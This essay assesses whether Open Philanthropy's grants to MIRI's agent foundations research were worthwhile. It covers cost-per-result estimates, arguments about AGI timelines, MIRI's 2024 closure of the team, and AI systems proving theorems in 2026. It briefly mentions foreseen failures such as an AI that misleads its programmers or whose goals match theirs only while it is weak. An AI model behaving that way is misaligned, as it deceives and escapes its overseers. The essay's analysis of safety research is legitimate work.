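Soares thought Dewey had summarised MIRI's reasoning fairly well, but he changed the emphasis. He expected most flaws in an AI system to be harmless or obvious, and worried more about early design choices that seem minor but later make a system extremely hard to control. His example was the decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a zero, whereas some other languages record the text's length at the start. If the zero is missing, a program keeps reading into whatever the computer has stored next, and attackers were still exploiting this weakness decades later.

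Soares agreed that no particular disaster motivated the work on logical uncertainty. Any machine that reasons about the physical world will lack some facts and leave some calculations unfinished, so he expected a theory that covers both to help in many ways. But he did not want readers to conclude that MIRI hoped to reduce the risk by studying AI in a "general and fairly undirected way". MIRI chose its research problems based on failures it thought it could foresee, such as a system that misleads its programmers or one whose goals match theirs only while it is weak.

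Another reply compared agent foundations to temporal logic. When several processes in a computer share the same data, they can all end up waiting for one another forever. Engineers use temporal logic to state requirements such as "any process that requests the data will eventually get it", and then check a design against them. These checks don't cover the program's speed or the look of its screen, but they prevent one kind of mistake. A theory of reasoning could likewise help AI designers with particular problems without completely describing any machine.

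The comparison also helps the academic case. Temporal logic began in the 1950s with Arthur Prior, a philosopher interested in statements that are true at some times and false at others. Computer scientists took it up in the 1970s.

### Four arguments and a shared premise

People who defend agent foundations as safety research don't all have the same argument in mind. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, separated four:

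- **Incidental utility.** The research teaches people something useful about AI safety, though other research might teach them more.
- **Deconfusion.** Nobody can make advanced AI safe while researchers are so confused about what reasoning and agency are. Clearing up the confusion would help even if it never led to an exact theory.
- **Precise specification.** The research will produce a theory exact enough for someone to build a safe advanced AI from the ground up.
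- **Prediction.** The theory will be exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do, even one whose workings nobody understands.

Precise specification requires a theory that works for at least one advanced AI, while prediction requires one that works for all of them. Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who argued for prediction, although some critics seemed to think MIRI was relying on it. The researcher John Wentworth did argue for prediction. Every argument except incidental utility also implies that agent foundations is the most important kind of safety research and that AI cannot be made safe without it.

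Rice and Manheim also summarize the case for prioritizing agent foundations as a logical formula. The formula joins "AI safety matters" to everything else with "and", so the whole case is false if AI safety does not matter. They say that the argument from incidental utility also depends on AI safety mattering, but they leave it out of the formula because its conclusion is more modest.

Similar arguments apply without AI, however. Philosophers would like to be less confused about rational choice even if that doesn't help anyone build anything. A theory that predicted the behaviour of every agent would transform economics and psychology, but hardly anyone expects one soon. The results so far fit a more modest claim, that agent foundations has cleared up a few old puzzles and stated some new ones precisely.

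Objections to the research also change. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues that MIRI's theories will always be too imprecise to support further layers of theory. Economists try to build such layers when they go from one person's preferences to trade between many people and then to inflation. If Shah is right, engineers will get little help from agent foundations, but philosophers value many theories that nobody could build on this way. Wei Dai, who invented updateless decision theory, stopped working on the subject partly because it might help people build powerful AI sooner. A donor who sees no danger in powerful AI would consider faster progress a benefit.

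### Pricing the work in student-years

The academic case and the AI-risk case fit into one rough formula. A grant is worth making if

*A* + (*p* × *V*) > *C*.

The grants are worth funding if *A* + *p* × *V* exceeds *C*, where *A* is the academic value of the research, *p* is the chance that it helps to make AI safe, *V* is the value of that help, and *C* is the value of what the money would achieve elsewhere. Setting AI risk aside makes *p* × *V* zero, so *A* alone has to exceed *C*.

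For a first estimate, let *C* be the research that the same money would buy from doctoral students. The 2016 review then gives a way to measure *A*, with some assumptions:

- MIRI's budget was about $2 million a year, so the 18 months that produced the five reviewed results cost $3 million.
- The five results were worth two years of a graduate student's work, the middle of the range of one to three years that Open Philanthropy gave.
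- They made up half the academic value of everything MIRI did in that time. This is a guess, but they can't have been all of it, because the review left out the grain of truth paper.
- A student costs $46,000 a year. ECRcentral's *NSF GRFP* (2019) gives this as the rate for the US government's main research fellowship, with $34,000 for the student and $12,000 for the university. NSF now pays $53,000.

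On these assumptions, MIRI produced four student-years of research, which students could have done for $184,000. That is about 6 cents for each dollar MIRI spent. Assuming one year or three instead of two gives 3 or 9 cents. The $3 million could have paid for 65 student-years, so MIRI would match the students only if the reviewers had undervalued its work by a factor of about 16.

The fellowship does not cover the full cost of a student, who also needs a supervisor's time and a place to work. If the true cost is twice the fellowship, MIRI's research was worth 12 cents per dollar, which is still far too little.

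Much of the gap comes from the cost of running an institute. In October 2016 MIRI had seven full-time technical staff and expected to spend about $1.75 million that year, or $250,000 for each of them. Some of this paid for administration, workshops and part-time researchers. For MIRI to be as good value as fellowships, each full-time researcher would have had to match the output of five or six students. An outstanding researcher can do that, but the reviewers saw little sign of it in most of the papers they read.

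### Counting logical induction

The estimate of one to three years was made before MIRI wrote up logical induction. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) credits that result with improving Open Philanthropy's view of MIRI's technical work, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation with a separate value for it.

A good unit is an ordinary doctorate. Five years at $46,000 cost $230,000.

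| Value of logical induction | Academic value of 18 months' work | Value per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| No separate value | $184,000 | 6 cents |
| 5 doctorates | $1.3 million | 44 cents |
| 12 doctorates | $2.9 million | 98 cents |
| 20 doctorates | $4.8 million | $1.59 |

Funding MIRI is as valuable as funding the students if logical induction is worth about 12 ordinary doctorates, or about six if a student really costs twice as much. Most doctoral theses have very few readers, and a single good answer to a question that philosophers have discussed since 1950 could easily be worth a dozen of them. But academic use of logical induction has been modest, and only one outstanding machine learning researcher is on record as very enthusiastic. A value between 5 and 20 doctorates seems reasonable, so the 18 months could be anything from a poor use of research money to a good one.

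But a funder deciding on a new grant has to ask how often such results will appear. If MIRI could produce one worth 12 doctorates every 18 months, future grants would also break even. If it took five years, the research would cost $10 million. One such result plus five years of the other research would be worth about $3.4 million, or 34 cents per dollar. MIRI worked on agent foundations from 2013 to 2024, and none of its later results has impressed outsiders as much as logical induction. The later years also cost much more, and MIRI kept much of the work secret. So the academic case looks much better for the period that produced logical induction than for the years that Open Philanthropy mostly paid for.

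### How far the AI-risk case outweighs the rest

Dewey's 10% estimate was for a mature field, which no single grant could create. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the field would need $100 million to mature and that each dollar contributes equally to the 10%. Then $3 million would buy a 0.3% chance of significantly helping to make AI safe.

Suppose also that this help would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by one percentage point, and that a catastrophe would cost only one year of the world's output, which was about $80 trillion in 2017. The help is then worth 1% of $80 trillion, or $800 billion, and *p* × *V* is 0.3% of that, or $2.4 billion. That is 800 times what MIRI spent. Adding or subtracting $184,000 of academic value, or adding a few million dollars for logical induction, barely changes the result, which would explain why Open Philanthropy said so little about the academic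 case.

On the same numbers, the academic case decides the question only if a donor sets AI risk aside almost completely. Without a separate value for logical induction, the research falls about $2.8 million short of its cost. If help with AI safety is worth $800 billion, a one-in-280,000 chance that the research provides it makes up the difference. Someone who merely doubts that AI is dangerous would probably put the chance higher than that.

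This doesn't settle the matter in MIRI's favour, because *C* changes as well. A donor who cares about even a tiny risk from AI can fund other ways to reduce it, whose potential benefit is just as enormous. The donor then has to compare agent foundations with other safety research. Dewey thought it less promising than training AI to reason as people do, and supported it partly because money alone could not buy much more of that other work.

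### A university grant or a malaria net?

For a donor who has set AI risk aside, the strength of the case depends on how the money would otherwise have been spent. A university or science agency has already decided to spend its money on research, so it can fairly compare the grants with funding doctoral students. By that standard, the academic case is weak on the reviewers' figures but respectable if logical induction deserves its later reputation.

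Universities also have standards for how a funder should choose. In *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy*, a philosopher of science objected that the 2017 grant was more than double a starting grant from the European Research Council. Open Philanthropy had relied heavily on one anonymous reviewer and had held no open competition. No journal had yet published "Logical Induction", though a shorter version had been through review at the TARK conference. The comparison of size needs adjusting because the European grant provides about €300,000 a year for one researcher's team, whereas Open Philanthropy's $1.25 million a year covered about half the costs of a whole institute. The objection to the procedure is stronger, since an agency that awarded this much on one unpublished opinion would have trouble defending the decision to the applicants it turned down.

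The standard is much higher for philanthropists who want to do as much good as possible. A common assumption is that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the recipient's income, so giving $1 to someone who lives on $500 a year does as much good as giving $100 to someone who lives on $50,000. Suppose agent foundations does as well as the average research, which returns $5 per dollar by Jones and Summers's conservative estimate. If the benefits go mainly to people in rich countries, giving cash to the poor does 20 times as much good. The gap is smaller if some of the benefits reach poor countries, and larger if the donor can find a health charity that does better than cash.

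Hardly any grant for pure mathematics could pass this test, so MIRI is not unusual in failing it. The test is also useless to a donor who values knowledge for its own sake. The university standard is a better way to judge whether the research was good for the price. But Open Philanthropy wanted to do the most good it could with its money, and would not otherwise have spent it on doctoral students in logic. To defend these grants without appealing to AI risk, one would have to show that they did more good than the best charities, and no estimate here comes close to showing that.

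### Suspicious convergence

Gregory Lewis's essay *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* explains why we should be suspicious if someone who supported the grants because of AI risk loses faith in that argument, but says they were excellent grants for logic anyway. In its main example, Oliver argues that giving to the opera is the best way to support the arts. When Eleanor says that she cares more about human welfare, Oliver replies that the opera happens to be best for that too.

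If two goals are unrelated and there are 100 ways to spend the money, the best choice for one has a 1% chance of being the best for the other. The chance is higher if the goals are related, but usually still low. People who run fast also tend to throw well, but the fastest runner in a country is very unlikely to be the best thrower, because luck and other abilities matter too, and top athletes have to train for one event at the expense of the other.

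MIRI's researchers kept results secret, put off writing papers for journals and moved on to software because they thought this would do more to make AI safe, but each choice made their work less useful to academics. A funder who wanted the best possible research in logic would have asked for nearly the opposite. Such a funder would also have had to compare MIRI with every other group of logicians, which Open Philanthropy had no reason to do.

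Lewis's warning has limits. Oliver might be biased and still be right, so Eleanor should listen to his arguments while allowing for the bias. One option is also more likely to be best in two ways when there are few to choose from. A donor who wanted to fund research on self-reference, logical uncertainty and decision theory together would have found almost nobody but MIRI doing it in 2016. But the donor would need a reason to want that combination, and AI risk is the usual one.

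The warning also applies mainly to claims that something is the best. Saying that some of MIRI's safety research was also good logic is not suspicious, because correct and original theorems serve both purposes.

Lewis suggests checking whether people reach the same conclusion regardless of which subject they encounter first. If only people who already loved the opera think it is best for human welfare, they are probably biased. Here, that would mean asking logicians and philosophers who have never taken an interest in AI risk to rank agent foundations against other projects in their fields. The professors who read MIRI's papers in 2016 did something fairly close to this, but nobody asked them to compare MIRI with other groups, and they never saw its work on logical induction.

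## Does the case depend on when advanced AI arrives?

Research meant to make AI safe has to be ready before the dangerous systems are, or soon enough afterwards to change how people build them. Broadly, then, the AI-risk case for the grants depends heavily on when advanced AI arrives. A logician who is curious about self-trust has no such deadline, but a near date for AGI would weaken the academic case for the grants too.

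### If AGI is decades away

If advanced AI is far off, a young theory has time to mature, but a sceptic also has a reason to wait. The economist Robin Hanson argues for waiting in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022). He expects AI to develop much as energy and transport did, with many competing suppliers, gradual improvement, and people mostly fixing problems as they appear. If an AI that scheduled taxis stopped sending them to passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. People have usually learned to control a technology by seeing in detail how it does particular jobs, which they can't do before it exists. A donor who waits can also invest the money and pay for more research later.

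Invested money grows slowly. At 5% a year after inflation, it doubles in about 14 years. If researchers' pay rises by 2% a year, the donor has to wait about 24 years to hire twice as many. The bigger advantage of waiting is that later researchers will know more.

Hanson allows for exceptions. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he says that a donor might have unusual influence by acting early, but should weigh that against the benefits of waiting. The exception he discusses most is "foom", Yudkowsky's scenario in which one AI suddenly becomes far more capable than everything else in the world. Nobody could then fix problems as they appeared, and Hanson acknowledges in the title of another post, *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, that this would be a reason to act early. He thinks foom is very unlikely because progress across a field as broad as "mental tasks" normally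 comes in many small steps. But he doesn't mind if small groups with small budgets prepare for it, and MIRI in 2016 fits that description fairly well.

The philosopher Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) gives a fuller account of when early work is worth more than late work. Ord starts from what he calls nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing distant threats clearly. Someone who starts early may therefore work on the wrong risk, take the wrong approach, or do something that others would have done anyway or that later tools would have made easy. For these reasons, Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. In a survey at the time, experts' median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040.

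Some kinds of work gain from an early start:

- **Changing course.** If a movement is heading in the wrong direction, it loses less by finding out sooner.
- **Self-improvement.** Someone who trains early has more years in which to use the training.
- **Growth.** An hour spent recruiting people early on might produce a hundred hours of work later.
- **Serial depth.** Some research has to happen in order, just as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next.

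Ord was least certain about serial depth, because he didn't know how many years ahead such research needs to begin.

Suppose a donor accepts the factor of ten and could also hire twice as many researchers by waiting. The money would then do 20 times as much good later, if AI had not arrived by then. Waiting would be better unless the donor was more than 95% sure that AI would come first. The factor of ten is only Ord's impression, but even with a factor of two, waiting would be better unless the donor was more than 75% sure.

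Agent foundations contains examples of both nearsightedness and serial depth. MIRI's early papers studied agents that act only on proofs, but AI developers went on to build neural networks. Logical induction grew out of two weaker papers that had to be written first. Ord also thought early research could be worthwhile for side effects such as showing whether a risk is credible or attracting academics to the subject. Open Philanthropy hoped MIRI would bring more people into AI safety, which is what Ord calls growth. If AGI is far away, this was a better reason for an early grant than the theorems were.

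Much of Ord's discount doesn't apply to a donor who cares about logic for its own sake. A theorem about self-trust is still interesting if AI turns out to work differently or to be harmless. The donor should still worry that other people would have proved it anyway, or that later tools would make it much easier to prove.

### What MIRI did when AGI looked near

In January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI thought it very unlikely that researchers would learn to make smarter-than-human AI safe in time to prevent human extinction. The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. Politicians and the public had also taken the risk more seriously than MIRI had predicted, so it now hoped for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human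 AI.

In June MIRI (2024) announced that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set the team up, had grown more pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes". MIRI's leaders decided against giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group that would use MIRI's legal and financial administration but have its own restricted funds. They still praised the team for "some stellar work over the years".

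MIRI's researchers expected more time than this suggests. When MIRI polled most of them in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. Logical induction had taken the team about three years from the start of the technical programme, so nine years was enough for several more results of that size. Soares and Yudkowsky must have thought that several more would not be enough, or that the team was unlikely to find them.

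Bourgon's announcement includes a dissent from the new priorities by someone at MIRI who thought research was what the organization did best in the medium to long term. The dissenter wanted more experimental work and more support for regulators, partly by using MIRI's experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks.

### Too slow, or on the wrong track?

MIRI mentions only speed in its notice, but its leaders had other doubts. According to the January announcement, Soares and Yudkowsky believed that people should not try to make advanced AI safe at their current level of intelligence. They wanted people to become smarter first, for example by running copies of human brains on computers, and then return to the problem. If they are right, a few more decades would not have been enough for the existing team.

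In the comments on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), a reader asked why MIRI was campaigning for a pause in AI development, the benefit of which is extra time to solve problems, but had stopped supporting people who were working on them. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that it still sponsored some research on AI safety and was open to projects that would pay off only if there was a pause, but its leaders "didn't have enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular" to keep supporting it. Bensinger still considered it good that the research existed. His reply suggests that the leaders doubted this approach more than other approaches, and not just that they thought all theory was too slow.

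In 2025 a MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion, judged the work more favourably, calling the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and saying that many of its ideas had become basic to how people in AI discuss agency. The employee also thought that MIRI's later research push had been the right bet, even though it produced essentially nothing. An employee has reasons to be generous, but the comment shows that not everyone at MIRI thought funding the team had been a mistake, even after MIRI closed it.

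Abram Demski, who lost his job when the team closed, continued the same research. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he reports that several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue. His main subject is still the tiling problem, and he hopes the answer will also show when people could justifiably trust an AI. He had not yet found funding and was asking readers for monthly donations. The following year, he and two colleagues published *Understanding Trust*, on the same problem.

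Demski also writes that secret research misses the feedback that public research gets, and that this probably slowed the work significantly, though some people at MIRI disagreed. If he is right, the team's pace is partly evidence against MIRI's secrecy. Logical induction came out before the secrecy policy began, and had an open draft and outside readers.

None of these people said that the mathematics was wrong or uninteresting. Their doubts are reasons to expect less benefit to AI safety from the research, and perhaps a lower chance of another big result, which would matter to an academic funder too. The doubts have little bearing on the quality of the team's published work.

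### Unfinished theory as instructions for an AI

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI safety on the Alignment Forum, argued in 2025 that slow research can be worth doing even if AGI is very near. His argument runs as follows:

1. Before AI becomes uncontrollable, there may be a period when it can do much of the research on making AI safe.
2. People will have to tell these systems what to work on, or else rely on the systems' own judgement.
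3. People can give better instructions for a line of research that somebody has already begun and partly understood.
4. Researchers should therefore make as much progress as they can on theories they have no hope of finishing, so that AI can finish them.

Nesov thought this mattered most for agent foundations and decision theory. Decision theory might take decades to become practical, whereas researchers who study the inner workings of language models can hope to use their results soon.

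The first step looks much more plausible now than in 2025, since AI systems have begun to prove major theorems. But the same ability reduces the value of any theorem that people hand over. If an AI could do a year of human theoretical work in a day, everything MIRI's team did between 2013 and 2024 would save it about 11 days. People would save it far more time by pointing out an important question it would otherwise miss. If finding the question is usually the hard part, as Soares said it was for logical induction, then Nesov's argument supports writing clear lists of problems more than it supports writing long proofs.

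One critic replied that short timelines still make this kind of research about a tenth as useful. A half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing, but its authors could have spent the time on the safety of existing AI systems or on government policy. The critic also worried that a mistaken theory could send the AI in the wrong direction, and thought people might do better to pass on a little good advice about method and how to check results. Researchers who have spent years on a theory also have an obvious motive to believe it will still matter.

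The worry about mistaken ideas is more serious for some parts of agent foundations than for others. An AI could check the proof that logical inductors exist, but it could not check in the same way whether functional decision theory is the right account of rational choice, because philosophers disagree about what would make an account right. If its developers presented that theory as settled, the AI might base a lot of work on a view that most academic specialists reject. The developers could reduce this danger by giving it the objections too.

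### Manheim's defence

In 2023, David Manheim, one of the two researchers who distinguished the four arguments for agent foundations, defended mathematical safety research after Yudkowsky had said that advanced AI would arrive too soon for it to have much effect. Manheim accepted that the research was unlikely to make AI safe within a few years but thought it was premature to give up on it.

One of his reasons is that even incomplete theory can help with practical work. Many machine learning researchers were studying safety problems that theorists had identified years earlier, and policymakers had used the theorists' arguments. This is a good reason to have funded the early, conceptual part of the programme, but a weaker reason to fund more theorems, unless they would also reveal problems that nobody had noticed.

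Manheim also argued that even if AGI could technically be built soon, governments might slow AI down, which would leave more time for research. And if AGI comes very soon, every approach is less likely to work, so a donor should give extra weight to the futures in which there is time to make a difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is an 80% chance that AGI is five years away and a 20% chance that it is 20 years away. In the first case, practical research lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point and theory doesn't help. In the second, theory lowers it by five points and practical research doesn't help. On average, theory then lowers the risk by 0.2 × 5 = 1 point and practical research by 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 points, even though AGI will probably arrive too soon for theory to help.

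Manheim's third argument is that the problem of controlling AI may continue after AGI arrives. Close supervision and regulation might control the first human-level systems for a decade or two. He doubted that these methods would work on systems far more capable than people, but thought that mathematicians could use that time to find better ones. If superintelligence follows AGI within a year or so, they will not have that time.

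Manheim also thought the work took little away from other safety research. He believed that safety research on language models was no longer short of money, and that people who are good at mathematical theory are not always suited to machine learning. That partly answers Nesov's critic, since Demski might not otherwise spend his time on experiments with language models. It is a weaker answer for a donor, who can move money more easily than researchers can change fields.

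### Could the theory speed up dangerous AI?

The decision theorist Wei Dai once asked Soares how he could tell whether MIRI's work was doing more good than harm. Soares replied that a good theory of logical uncertainty was "quite likely to shorten AI timelines". He accepted this drawback because he would rather have 10 years that ended with AI built on a proper understanding of reasoning than 20 years that ended with AI built from "19 years of hacks and 1 year of patches".

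Soares justified the trade by assuming that AI would almost certainly turn out badly by default. On that assumption, faster progress mostly brings forward a disaster that was coming anyway, while a sound theory creates some chance of avoiding it. The trade looks much worse to someone who thinks AI has a 90% chance of turning out well without the theory. The theory could then raise the chance of a good outcome by ten percentage points at most, and losing ten years of preparation might easily lower that chance by more.

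So far there is little sign of either effect. Developers built today's language models without a theory of logical uncertainty, so logical induction neither noticeably sped up their development nor gave them better foundations. Manheim thought this kind of mathematical work was among the safety research least likely to make AI more powerful. One reader was less sure and had avoided publishing several ideas for more than a year because they seemed close to methods for better planning.

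The danger is smaller if AGI is very near, because a theory that comes too late to make AI safe usually also comes too late to speed it up. Nesov's proposal is an exception, since an AI that can complete a theory of reasoning can also use it to design a more capable AI. When another reader asked Manheim whether language models might speed up mathematical safety research, he said he would prefer a pause. He didn't expect AI to help safety research more than it helped people build powerful AI, so he thought an AI able to do this work would be bad news overall.

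### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasters now disagree mostly about whether AI will transform the world within a few years or a few decades. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is at the early end. It revised its estimates after the evaluator METR found that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for most of the difference. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a company will probably have AI that can replace its human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. It puts the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

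*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a podcast in which Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of that forecast, discussed it with Ege Erdil, a more cautious researcher. They differed mainly on how likely AI is to improve explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029. Ord gives a still wider range in *Broad Timelines* (2026). He thinks there is an 80% chance that transformative AI is between three and 100 years away, and that nobody has enough evidence to be much more precise.

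| Forecaster | Chance that it has not happened by early 2029 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Less than 50% | Before 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | About 80% | 2040 |
| Ord, March 2026 | About 90% | 2038 |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the three define the event differently, and Erdil's 2040 is for full automation. They disagree partly because AI does best at tasks with clear instructions and quick feedback. Wiblin (2026) points out in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that it is uncertain how soon AI will be as good at long, messy jobs, such as running a shop, and that some parts of AI research may be of that kind.

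A donor can use such forecasts to adjust the value of a slow project. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its value. A theory that takes 12 years, his median, keeps about half. He includes foundational research in the slow work that people in AI safety probably undervalue, and guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should still choose it about half the time. On Kokotajlo's forecast, a theory that needs more than two years keeps less than half its value, unless AI development pauses or AI can finish the theory.

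In 2014 Ord advised leaving most specific research until later, and in 2026 he wants more research that takes years to pay off. These positions are consistent, because in 2014 he expected to have 25 to 35 years before advanced AI arrived. If the median arrival date is 2038, research that takes a decade would need to start soon.

Current forecasts make it less likely that the grants of 2016 to 2020 helped AI safety. Open Philanthropy's advisers thought the research especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, that is, by 2036. Ord's median forecast is 2038, and Kokotajlo's is well before 2036. But Open Philanthropy could not have known that forecasts would shorten so much. According to Ord, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about five within five years.

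### Which parts of the case depend on the date?

The AI-risk case is strongest if AGI is neither very near nor very far. If it arrives within a few years, the theory will come too late unless governments impose a pause or AI systems take over the research. If it is 50 years away, most of the theory could wait, and the best reason for an early grant is that it attracts people to the field.

The academic case is strongest if AGI is far away. Engineers have usually found a use for new logic only after decades. Suppose someone proves a theorem in 2016, an AI can prove it on request by 2040, and engineers first need it in 2060. The engineers would have had the theorem in time anyway, so the early proof brings them no practical benefit. Anyone who enjoyed or built on the theorem before 2040 still gained something, but most of the long-term return that economists count in favour of basic research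 would be gone. This applies equally to grants for any pure mathematics, such as number theory.

The arrival date of advanced AI doesn't affect whether MIRI's published theorems are correct and original, whether MIRI produced them at a reasonable cost, or whether another funder would have paid for them in 2016. A short timeline therefore doesn't change the academic merit of the weaker papers or of logical induction. But someone who funded the research in 2016 for its long-term benefits, without considering AI, was still betting that machines would not soon be able to do the same work.

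## What is a human theorist worth when machines prove theorems?

In July 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, listed some likely reasons why AI could not yet do good mathematical research by itself, including problems with long-term planning and consistency, and a lack of training data (quoted in Willison, 2025). He allowed that developers might soon solve all of these problems. Fifteen months later AI was settling hundreds of open questions, and anyone who pays a logician now has to ask what the logician can do that a computer could not do for less money.

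### The price of a proof

At the start of August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results on long-standing problems in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's estimate that finding the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in computing at its normal prices. This seems to be the total for all ten, but even $2,000 each would be far less than a person would cost. Henry Yuen (2026) recalls in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he spent a couple of years as a graduate student on the subject of one of the ten results.

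On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 more manuscripts, on 372 problems, and withdrew three of them the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The model had tried about 4,000 problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model solved 63% of the 372 completely and special cases of another 27%. Almost every result came from a single AI agent and a single prompt (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026).

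Leech and colleagues put the average computing cost of a result at very roughly $100 to $1,000, counting only the successful attempts. OpenAI paid for nearly 11 attempts for each problem on which the model made progress, so if every attempt cost the same, each success cost about $1,100 to $11,000. The most striking result, that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a certain region, probably cost much more.

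In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. Computer scientists already had one method that was very nearly as fast as possible and another that was as fast as possible but relied on random choices. For decades nobody could find a method that was as fast without the randomness. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the paper's statement that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Its human authors verified the work and then simplified it. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who like him is a theoretical computer scientist, once spent about two years on the problem.

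This way of working quickly became normal. Also in November, Yupan Liu used AI to help prove a result about quantum computing that would have been one of the year's best in 2025. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson admits he nearly forgot the result within days, and writes that the use of AI "didn't even raise an eyebrow".

The best-known results of 2026 are mostly in number theory, geometry and the theory of computation rather than the subjects MIRI studied, but some are close to logic. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a method to tell whether any given equation has a solution in whole numbers, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such method exists. The same question about fractions stayed open because nobody could find the right kind of formula to pick out the whole numbers among the fractions. OpenAI's model settled it with an argument that doesn't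 need such a formula.

In November Anthropic and OpenAI also proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Aaronson notes that both proofs end with diagonalization, a technique Turing used in 1936. A model that can do this could presumably prove new theorems about self-trust or reflective oracles if somebody told it which ones to try.

### What else does a theorist do?

Proving is only one part of theoretical work. Someone also has to choose the question, find definitions that make it precise, check the proof and explain it to other people.

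The October release is poor evidence about whether AI can choose questions, because OpenAI gave the model its problems. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) describes an AI proof from this period that settled a conjecture about quantum computers he and Ambainis had posed in 2009. The mathematician Terence Tao expects this division of labor to last for a while. Willison (2026) quotes a profile of Tao that describes possible large collaborations in which people do the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work.

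But finding the right definition is creative too, and machines have begun to do it. One problem asks how many colours are needed to colour every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. Seven are enough. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey showed that four are not, by finding an arrangement of 1,581 points that needs five. OpenAI's model has now shown that five are not enough either. It showed that any colouring with five colours would lead to a better-behaved kind, which it called weak measurable, and then that no colouring of that kind exists. Mathematicians had studied measurable colourings before, but nobody had used them to prove something about all colourings. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, first assumed that the model had searched for a bigger arrangement of points.

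Checking proofs is now partly automatic. Lean, a proof assistant like the one Fallenstein and Kumar used, can verify every step of a proof, and machines now write the Lean code too. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an Anthropic model finished a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem before the mathematician Kevin Buzzard could complete a human project to do the same.

A person still has to check that the theorem in the code is the theorem in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a short version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of that version, which would expose the mistake. A mistake that made the theorem too easy would be worse. If someone formalised logical induction and accidentally defined "efficient trader" so that no such traders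 existed, every sequence of prices would count as a logical inductor, and Lean would accept a worthless proof.

About 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with some Lean code, but Xena found that in around 38 of 290 cases the code did not even state the main theorem. Reading the statements can take a lot of work. One recent machine-written proof, of a theorem that classifies the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome the technology but expect that a rush to formalise everything would at best waste resources.

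If anything, explaining has become harder. Moshkovitz worked for many years towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. OpenAI's model proved it in October. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Moshkovitz's first impressions that nobody could read the resulting paper without AI help and that its citations were often irrelevant. Moshkovitz had to ask another model to assemble a key claim from pieces scattered through the text. Mathematicians had already complained about the August papers, and one told Scientific American that OpenAI should meet the same academic standards as everyone else (*OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, 2026).

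Explanation matters a great deal for the academic case, because a proof that nobody understands adds little to what people know about logic. An explanation matters less to an engineer who only needs the theorem to be true. Aaronson thinks people who understood the ideas in all 372 sets of results could use them for many new things, but adds that AI could also do this if people are content to let it.

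### How much of logical induction was proof?

Logical induction shows how hard it is to separate these parts. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote well over a hundred pages about one short requirement, that no efficient trader can exploit the prices.

The requirement was arguably nearly all of the achievement. Philosophers had known about the problem since 1950, and ten of the properties they had wanted follow from the requirement. Many of the proofs work by finding a trader who could profit if the prices lacked the property in question. Given the definitions, a model that can prove VP ≠ VNP would probably produce most of these proofs in an afternoon. This fits Soares's view that the hard part of MIRI's work was finding the question.

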